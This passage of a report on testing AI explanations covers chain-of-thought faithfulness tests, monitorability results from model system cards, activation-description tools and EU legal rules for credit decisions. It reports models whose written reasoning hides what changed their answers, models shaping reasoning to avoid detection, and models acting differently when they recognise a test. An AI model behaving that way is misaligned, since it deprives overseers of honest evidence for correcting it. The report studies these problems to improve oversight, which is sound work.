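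To check these scores, the researchers asked 48 people to rate six explanations of predictions about whether a telecom customer would leave. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations. For each explanation and dimension, the researchers averaged the human ratings and the language model's ratings, which gave 32 pairs. The correlation between the human and model averages was 0.693, where 1 would mean that both ranked all 32 in the same order.

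This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it combines ratings of different dimensions. Across the whole study, the language model scored clarity much higher (5.70 on average) than actionability (2.89). If people also rate clarity higher, the correlation will be positive even if the model cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. A program that gave every explanation a 6 for clarity and a 3 for actionability would then also produce a positive correlation.

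A lender choosing between two letters needs a judge that ranks explanations correctly on a given dimension. The language model's correlation with people ranged from 1.00 for simplicity, through 0.39 for clarity, to −0.89 for actionability. On actionability, which matters greatly to a refused applicant, the model ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. Each correlation is based on only four explanations, so none is reliable.

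The language model also had little basis for judging faithfulness. It was given a description of the task, the prediction and the explanation, but it could not run the model being explained to check whether the explanation was true. Its faithfulness scores for SHAP and LIME showed almost no correlation with the results of a deletion test (−0.13) but correlated strongly with measures of stability (up to 0.75). The prompts named the explanation method, so the scores may partly reflect what the language model's training data said about SHAP and LIME.

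Even close agreement with people's ratings would not show that an explanation helps anyone understand a model or make better decisions. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accuracy at no more than 0.24 on average. Suppose that a language model's scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.693, and that those ratings correlate with understanding at 0.24. If *r* is the correlation between the language model's scores and understanding, the mathematics of correlation only guarantees that

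$$0.693\times0.24-\sqrt{(1-0.693^2)(1-0.24^2)}\;\le\; r\;\le\;0.693\times0.24+\sqrt{(1-0.693^2)(1-0.24^2)}$$

This puts *r* between −0.53 and 0.87. The calculation combines figures from two different studies, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that explanations that the language model scores higher could even be harder to understand.

A newer language model might match people's ratings more closely, but it would then also reproduce their mistakes. In the chess experiment, people did not rate the actionable explanations significantly higher than the placebic ones, so even perfect predictions of their ratings would not have shown that the actionable explanations taught them more.

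Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using language models to screen large numbers of explanations and find those that need closer study. They do not propose this as a substitute for testing explanations with people. The invented lender could use a language model to compare twenty drafts of its refusal letter and discard those that seem confusing. It would still have to give the remaining drafts to applicants and ask them to name a change that would lead to approval.

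## Explanations written by language models

A language model can also write its own explanations. Suppose the invented lender replaces its decision trees with a language model that reads the whole application, decides whether to approve it, and writes a paragraph of reasons. Separate software used a fixed formula to calculate explanations from the trees' scores, so the lender could check that software on a table with known answers. The language model generates both its decision and its reasons as text, with no formula connecting them, and the reasons can be wrong even if every part of the system works as designed.

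Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so the reasoning can influence the decision. But the model can also draw on the application directly, so the decision doesn't have to depend on the reasoning. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists chains of thought among post hoc explanations, alongside feature attributions. It contrasts both with models that people can read directly, so the label "post hoc" applies even though the reasoning comes before the answer.

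The lender could instead ask the model to explain its decision afterwards. This explanation, called a self-explanation, cannot have influenced the decision. It may still be accurate, but an outsider who saw the application and the refusal could write a similar paragraph, so the lender needs evidence that the model's version contains information the outsider's would not.

Other tools describe a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A separately trained language model turns these numbers into sentences and can make its own mistakes.

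These explanations tend to be fluent, which makes them more plausible but no more faithful. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including many explanations of decisions, so they can write a convincing paragraph about missed payments for almost any refusal, even one that depended on the applicant's postcode. The tests below therefore compare the text with what the model does.

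### Inserting a cue that changes the answer

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out a cue that changed its answer. Researchers have refined the test since then, and it usually has four steps:

1. Run the model without the cue and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the cue is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, which the researchers pick at random from those the model did not choose.
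3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

Suppose the lender takes 1,000 applications that its model refuses and adds the line "The branch manager thinks this should be approved." The model then approves 120 of them. Its reasoning mentions the manager in 72 of these, but gives the manager's opinion as a reason in only 48. In the other 24, it justifies the approval on other grounds. The score is therefore 60% if any mention counts and 40% if the reasoning has to rely on the cue.

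*Lie to Me* (2026) uses a strict rule, under which mentioning a cue does not count if the reasoning only dismisses it or checks it independently. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses three labels, for cues that the reasoning never mentions, mentions but does not use, or uses as a reason. The lender should report all three counts, because a score of 40% or 60% is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

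The lender also has to allow for chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. If 20 of the 1,000 refusals turned into approvals on a second run without the cue, about 20 of the 120 switches probably had nothing to do with the manager, and the reasoning in those cases correctly omitted the manager's opinion. Excluding those 20 would raise the strict score from 40% to as much as 48%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then adding a cue that suggests a particular wrong answer. The model is unlikely to give that answer by chance. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so a chance switch is more likely to match the cue and the lender needs the second run.

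The test detects only the influence of cues that testers thought to insert. A perfect score for the manager's remark would not show whether the reasoning also mentions a postcode's influence. The test also misses cues that strengthen a decision the model would have made anyway, because these cues do not change the answer.

A low score can also be misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the manager's remark might lead the model to give more weight to the applicant's long employment. Reasoning that named the employment record as the deciding factor would then be correct, though incomplete.

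### Altering or cutting the written reasoning

A tester can also change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. It gives an example of a failure in which a misleading hint changes the answer but barely changes the reasoning, so the hint must have affected the answer without going through the written reasoning.

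Suppose the lender collects 200 rejections in which the model's reasoning cites a missed payment. It edits the reasoning to say that the payment record is clean, leaves the application unchanged, and has the model continue from there. The model then approves 130 of the applications. As a control, the lender changes only an irrelevant detail in the reasoning, such as the name of the applicant's town, and 6 decisions change. The text about the missed payment therefore affected many of the decisions. In a simpler test, the lender deletes the reasoning and asks for the decision immediately. If the model still rejects the application, the text was not necessary for that decision.

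*Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer, and sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer. Sufficiency is weaker evidence that the model relied on the reasoning, because reasoning that ends "so this application should be refused" is sufficient even if the model would have refused the application regardless of the reasoning.

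The test cannot show why 70 decisions did not change. The model may not have used its written reasoning, or it may have relied on the correct payment record in the application instead of the edited sentence. The 130 changed decisions also do not show that the reasoning was complete. A postcode might have made the model more likely to write about the missed payment, in which case the written sentence would have affected the decision without revealing the postcode's influence. The test also cannot be used on self-explanations, because editing them cannot change a decision the model has already made.

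### Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

Forward simulation also works for language models. The tester writes variants of the original input, a reader predicts the model's answer to each, and the tester runs the model to check. The reader can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. The reader has to predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so the instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a reminder that the model makes mistakes.

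Suppose the lender's model explains a refusal by writing, "I refused this application because of the missed payment. With a clean record, I would have approved it." The lender writes 20 variants of the application, changing details such as the loan's purpose and the applicant's job, and gives half of the variants a clean payment record.

| Variants (all figures invented) | Answer the explanation implies | Variants | Model gives that answer |
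|---|---|---|---|
| Clean payment record | Approve | 10 | 5 |
| Missed payment | Refuse | 10 | 9 |
| All | | 20 | 14 |

The explanation's precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers:

$$\frac{14}{20}=70\%$$

This figure does not show the result that matters most to the applicant. According to the explanation, a clean record would lead to approval, but the model approved only five of the ten variants with a clean record. Something else must have led to the refusal of the other five, and the lender can look for it by comparing them with the five that were approved.

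The lender also needs to know how well a reader predicts without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase protocol for measuring this. The reader sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed question in both phases, but sees the explanation only in the second. If a reader in the invented test got 12 of the 20 right without the explanation and 14 with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. With only 20 variants, this could easily be chance, since the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The lender would need hundreds of variants, drawn from many applications.

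Chen and colleagues, who adapted the test to language models in 2023, measured accuracy only with explanations. Recent studies that also measure accuracy without them disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations from leading models helped readers predict the models' behaviour in seven domains. It used variants from existing data instead of having a language model invent them. It also found that the models benefited from privileged knowledge of themselves, which would answer the worry that an outsider could have written the same explanation.

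*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, did not improve the predictions of any of the five language models acting as readers. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were wrong. Even a rough guide may help a weak reader, but a strong reader has more accuracy to lose by trusting a false explanation.

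The studies tested different models and kinds of behaviour, so both results may be right. Explanations may help with ordinary decisions but fail on unusual ones. That would be a serious limitation for the lender, because the refusals that look wrong are the ones that most need explaining.

An explanation can have high precision without giving the model's real reason. If the model relied on postcodes where missed payments are common, an explanation that cited missed payments could still predict most of its answers. The test would expose the error only if some variants separated the two factors, for example by pairing a clean payment record with such a postcode. Precision also ignores variants for which the explanation implies no answer. A vague explanation that implies answers to only 3 of 20 variants, all correct, has a precision of 100%, so the lender should report how many variants each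 explanation covers.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing GPT-6 Astra

The companies that build language models run some of these tests themselves, mostly to learn whether a monitor, usually a second language model, can detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. It overlaps with faithfulness, because a monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot detect an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

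OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three kinds of test. Intervention tests insert something, such as a hint, and a monitor judges whether it influenced the model's answer. Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

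The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72. One that flagged everything would score zero, since it would clear nothing. OpenAI also discards an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the cases show a detectable effect, which is another way to deal with the chance switches in the manager example.

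OpenAI's curves show that, averaged across the tests, Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of text. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrows when the reasoning is longer, but in two sets of tests Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer lengths. In those tests, the inserted change shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". A reader would find nothing wrong with such a text, so its fluency is poor evidence that it describes how the model reached its answer.

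In one of those two sets, which concerns health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the inserted change more often than its predecessor's did. The text users see had become more faithful, even though the reasoning behind it had become less faithful. An assessor who reports that a model's explanations are faithful therefore has to specify which text the test covered.

OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can shape its reasoning to order provides weaker evidence when it reasons. For reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the success rates were:

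| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI released Astra despite these results, arguing that they came largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that in other tests Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. However, the independent-looking rationales appeared in tests without such instructions, so the first argument does not apply to them. The second argument is about the model's behavior and is not evidence that its reasoning is a good explanation.

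The company also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations, but it gives no number for that limit. The tests informed the release decision but had no acceptance threshold like the one the invented lender set for its letters. With such a threshold, outsiders would have known in advance what result would stop a release.

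The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models can control the form of their reasoning and how well they can solve problems without writing any reasoning down. Better basic training and some design changes improved the ability to work without written reasoning, while later training could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

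### Describing a model's internal activity

If a model's own text leaves out its reasons, an assessor can try to find them in its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool from the AI company Anthropic that does this with two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

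$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) is its description and *R* rebuilds the activation from it. Nobody has to label activations with their meaning, which nobody knows in advance.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a small reconstruction error proves only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is accurate. Similarly, a reference number lets a lender find an applicant's file without revealing anything about the applicant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

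Evidence from a related tool supports the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev used written descriptions to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates and succeeded 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the procedure worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the tool that wrote the descriptions.

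Researchers have therefore looked for checks that do not depend on rebuilding the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) generates stories and marketplace scenes from fixed templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation could contain and can mark each claim in a description true or false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separately scores how much information a reader can recover from a description, whether the context supports its claims, and how well it is written. Separate scores matter because a description can contain both useful information and invented details.

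*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests that resemble an auditor's work, run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the researchers give the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model gets the last question wrong, they remove that square and run the model again. If the answer changes, the square had influenced it. A judge then reads a description of the model's activity at the last square and says whether the model was misled, and the researchers compare this judgment with the known result.

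The descriptions contain real information. In another test, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying details such as an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. But the descriptions also contained many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

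More training did not always help either. All test scores improved during the first 100 rounds, but two then declined, even though the tool kept getting better at rebuilding activations. This is direct evidence that a tool can improve on its training measure while becoming less useful to an auditor. Scores on the black-square test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and a better design did not raise them.

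Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether several tools of this kind could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript alone. This is a serious weakness for the invented lender, because refused applicants need that kind of prediction.

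Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of its activations revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but this did not appear in its text. They checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

Anthropic measured how often a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, made choices linked to awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for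 Opus 5. As cheema points out, the figure does not measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit's results. The figure also depends on the reliability of the tools that produced the readings.

The 43% is also not reported against a limit that would have held back the model. In September 2026, when it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to a measurement of how well its models explain themselves.

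In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that written reasoning will become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Lindsey points to OpenAI's results for Astra and to Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect models' internal activity directly.

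Because the descriptions can contain false claims, the lender should use such a tool only to decide what to test. If the description of a refusal mentioned the applicant's postcode, the lender could change the postcode, run the model again several times and see whether the decision changed. The evidence would then come from the model's decisions, and a false description would waste only a few runs.

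## Legal sufficiency: what laws and supervisors require before use

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still be legally insufficient. It is legally sufficient if it meets the legal requirements that apply to it, as courts and regulators interpret them. Adequacy depends instead on requirements that the organisation sets for itself.

A lender's legal compliance is separate from whether its explanations help applicants. If a loan officer makes every decision and only consults the model's score, the strictest EU rules on automated decisions may not apply, and a letter that tells the applicant nothing useful could still comply with them. A lender could also break the law by giving its officers no instructions for interpreting the score, even if applicants understand their letters perfectly.

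Legal sufficiency is also harder to test in advance. Laws use words such as "meaningful" without setting a threshold, and courts may not interpret them until years after a system is released. Whether an explanation suffices can also depend on the field of law, as Fresz and colleagues concluded when they derived criteria for explanations from European law.

### Duties before release and rights after a decision

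If the invented lender started lending in the EU, two regulations would matter most for its explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data an organisation uses. The AI Act regulates AI systems and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to a notice from the leasing trade body Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

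The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. The lender built its own model, so it is both provider and deployer.

| Rule | What the lender must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Make the system transparent enough for its users and supply instructions | Before release |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Before release |
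| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Tell applicants about automated decisions and the logic involved | Around the time it obtains their data |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explain the logic involved to an applicant who asks | On request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Let the applicant contest the decision, express a view and have a human intervene | After the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision |

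The last three rows still require work before release. If the lender does not save the inputs and model version behind each refusal, it cannot give a true explanation to someone who asks six months later.

### What the AI Act requires of explanations

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

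Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. The lender can test this with its loan officers. In the earlier invented experiment, explanations raised the officers' accuracy but cut the number of model errors they caught from 10 to 2, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

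Only Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

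None of these articles names SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method, so it is open to dispute whether they require explanation methods at all. On one reading they do not, because the Act requires a result that a provider could achieve with a readable model, good documentation and trained staff. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. On the other reading they do, because an officer who sees a score of 0.30 from a large collection of decision trees cannot interpret it correctly without something that connects the score to the application.

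The wording favours the first reading, since legislators could have named a particular technique if they wanted to require one. In practice, a lender with an unreadable model may still need an explanation technique. If the model alone refuses an applicant, the lender cannot reliably state the main elements of the decision without finding out which features mattered. The main elements may also include an officer's own reasons if the officer weighed the score against other evidence.

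The lender would check its own compliance, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves without an outside body.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. National Law Review places credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, and warns organisations not to treat the delay as a broad pause.

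Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act exempts many systems placed on the market or put into service before the Act's requirements for them start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that released its model in November 2027 might therefore avoid Articles 13 and 14 until it significantly changed the model's design, but the GDPR already applies in full.

### The missing technical standards

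The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards meant to give the Act's general requirements technical detail. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC TS 6254, the specification on explainability, does not create this presumption.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but they were still unfinished that November, when it proposed postponing the duties. A draft numbered prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The new dates are fixed, so a late standard won't postpone a lender's duties. The lender can set its own thresholds now and compare them with the standard later.

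### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR's requirements are clearer because the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has interpreted them. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a case similar to a loan refusal. A mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, claiming a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, because it had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, and CK went back to court.

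The second Austrian court saw signs that the company's information was false. According to that information, CK had very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The court's expert recommended disclosing the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

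The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used. It must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, because its main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision.

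A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The same reasoning would rule out sending the refused loan applicant a printout of every tree in the model. The Court added that a complicated process does not release a company from its duty to explain.

The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the finding to the Austrian judges, so it did not approve every letter that gives one.

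A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such rulings also bind other national courts that face a similar issue. The Austrian data protection authority notified the trade association for financial service providers of the judgment within two weeks (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

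### Tests that a provider can derive from the judgment

The Court prescribed no tests, but a provider can turn its requirements into several and run them before release.

| What the Court requires | A test before release | A failing result |
|---|---|---|
| The person understands which data the company used | Test applicants read the letter and list the data | They leave out income because the letter mentions only the missed payment |
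| The explanation describes what the company actually did | Test applicants read the explanation with the outcome hidden and guess the outcome | Most readers of a refusal expect an approval, as CK might have |
| The explanation is concise and intelligible | Test applicants answer questions after one reading | They cannot say what −0.25 means |
| The person can contest the decision | The lender plants an error in each test applicant's file and asks for objections | They accept a missed payment that was never theirs |

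The second test hides the outcome to check whether the explanation gives any indication of it. This complements the computed tests of faithfulness, which the lender should run on the exact model that makes the decisions.

After reading the invented counterfactual letter, 86% of test applicants named a change that would reverse the refusal, which is a good result. The letter could still fail the first test because it mentions only one of the features that led to the refusal. The lender's model uses dozens of features, and listing them all might make the letter too long to count as concise. The lender could name the decisive factors on the first page and list the rest of the data on a second.

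The fourth test can show which details people need. Suppose 100 test applicants each have a file that wrongly includes someone else's missed payment. Fifty receive a letter that says only "missed payment", and the other 50 also see the date and the creditor's name. If 12 people in the first group object and 41 in the second (both figures invented), most people need the date and name to use their right to object. A court might still demand more than the lender did, so the results are evidence of compliance but don't guarantee it.

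### What legal professionals thought of the explanations

Legal professionals who examined explanations from standard software found them hard to understand and incomplete. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) invited about 30 experts on the GDPR and automated decisions to take part in a study, received nine valid questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

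The experts acted as internal legal consultants to an imaginary bank. The researchers trained a model on German credit data and used it to generate the explanations. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three types of explanation for individual refusals: SHAP charts, a table of counterfactuals from the program DiCE, or a pair of rules from LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. They judged each type twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had misjudged.

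The experts generally considered the chart of the whole model unsuitable for contesting a decision, and one complained that it did not refer to the customer's own case. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help customers contest a decision, but most did not think the counterfactuals would let anyone verify that the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but did not think they would help in assessing discrimination. The experts were evenly split on whether the single-decision SHAP charts would help with contesting a decision, and their opinion of the charts for verifying lawfulness was strongly negative. LORE received the most varied ratings for understanding, but only four people had seen it.

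Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to the experts. One said that the same information was necessary either way, because what mattered was how the model worked. State and colleagues could not say that any one method complies with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation let people exercise their rights.

The study had too few participants to rank the methods. It also asked lawyers what an average customer would understand, without testing any customers. Several experts suggested plain text instead of charts, so a well-written letter based on the same SHAP values might have fared better. The study is still good evidence against assuming that a well-known method makes an explanation lawful.

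### Whether explanations give people grounds to contest a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even true post hoc explanations cannot provide sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. They judge lenders by the lenders' own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay. Since it cannot know who will, it commits to approving anyone whose probability of repayment, given their features, exceeds a threshold. A refusal is "epistemically incorrect" if the applicant's true probability is above the threshold but the lender's model or data put it below.

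An explanation that conflicts with common sense may show that the model is wrong about either this case or a similar one, without showing which. In the invented model, someone with a missed payment is refused at an income of £24,999 and approved at £25,001. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the counterfactual proves that one of the decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME, when it shows a feature pushing the decision the wrong way, and for anchors, when the model's rule conflicts with a reason that people consider sufficient.

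They propose three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is proof that the data is incorrect. If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, correcting the record raises the score from 0.30 to 0.70, and the lender would have to doubt its own model to defend the refusal. Another is information the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. The lender has no formula for weighing it, so the two sides have to negotiate.

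The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. A developer makes many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can lead to different decisions about the same person. Let *q* be the share of equally good models that would approve the applicant. If approval is correct, a model drawn at random is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. If refusal is correct, it is wrong with probability *q*. Whichever is correct,

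$$\Pr(\text{wrong decision})\ge\min(q,\,1-q)$$

If 35 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse, the chance of a wrong decision is at least about 35%. That is a strong reason to have a person review the application, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because the calculation does not show which group of models is right. The lender could measure this disagreement before release and send applicants with split results to its loan officers.

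The best reply draws on *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), which separates evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and requires only the first for a decision to count as contestable. An applicant who discovers an implausible jump at £25,000 may have shown a serious possibility of error without proving that the refusal was wrong. A reviewer with access to the records can then look for proof.

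Counterfactuals can be stronger evidence when the complaint is discrimination, an issue that Freiesleben and colleagues largely set aside. If an applicant would have been approved had only their race been different, Huang and Grote consider this a basis for demanding that the lender revoke the decision, even if a smaller change to some other feature would also have led to approval.

However, the lender chooses which counterfactual to send, and it may not be the one the applicant needs. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Someone looking for discrimination therefore has to check combinations of characteristics. With *k* yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 combinations, or 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. To find mistakes in the data, Huang and Grote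 recommend a simpler approach, where the lender shows applicants their records and asks them to confirm that everything is correct.

Both papers propose letting people submit a limited number of "what if" questions to the model. Huang and Grote would also provide case workers, because someone may know their own circumstances well without realising which ones matter. They acknowledge that answers can help people game the model, and that enough answers could let someone reconstruct it or infer private information. Before release, the lender could give test applicants ten questions each and count how many applicants find a planted fault, with and without a case worker's help.

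Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that companies should not be able to satisfy the GDPR with post hoc explanations alone. This goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, under which a company may be able to explain the logic involved by showing how a change in the data would alter the result. But the judgment supports them on incorrect data, because it confirms that people have a separate right to check their data. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, similarly argues that technical details alone do not give applicants knowledge they can act on. A lender would be unwise to rely on a letter explaining what changes would alter its decision without also showing applicants their data and letting them submit new evidence.

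### What financial supervisors look for

When financial supervisors look at explanations, they want to know whether a bank understands and controls the risks of its models, including the risk of losing money. Refused applicants are only one of their concerns.

Existing guidelines on model risk often deal with explainability only implicitly, through requirements for documentation, validation and oversight, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide. The paper argues that supervisors could allow a complex model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank manages the risks. A more accurate model can help a bank avoid bad loans, and a strict demand for explanations could force it to use a worse one. For models that determine how much capital a bank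 must hold, the safeguards could include restricting them to certain kinds of exposure or setting a minimum for the calculated capital.

This argument is reasonable for models that estimate the risk of a whole portfolio, because supervisors can limit the damage from an error without understanding each output. It is weaker for individual refusals, because a capital minimum protects a bank's depositors but not an applicant whom the model has misjudged. In the EU, the lender would still have to explain the refusal under the GDPR, even with a financial supervisor's permission.

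Canada's banking supervisor will apply Guideline E-23 to AI and other models from 1 May 2027. The guideline covers a model's design, review, deployment, monitoring and retirement, and calls for closer scrutiny of riskier models. A bank could use its faithfulness and stability results as evidence in the review, but it would still need separate tests with customers.

### Review before a medical product reaches the market

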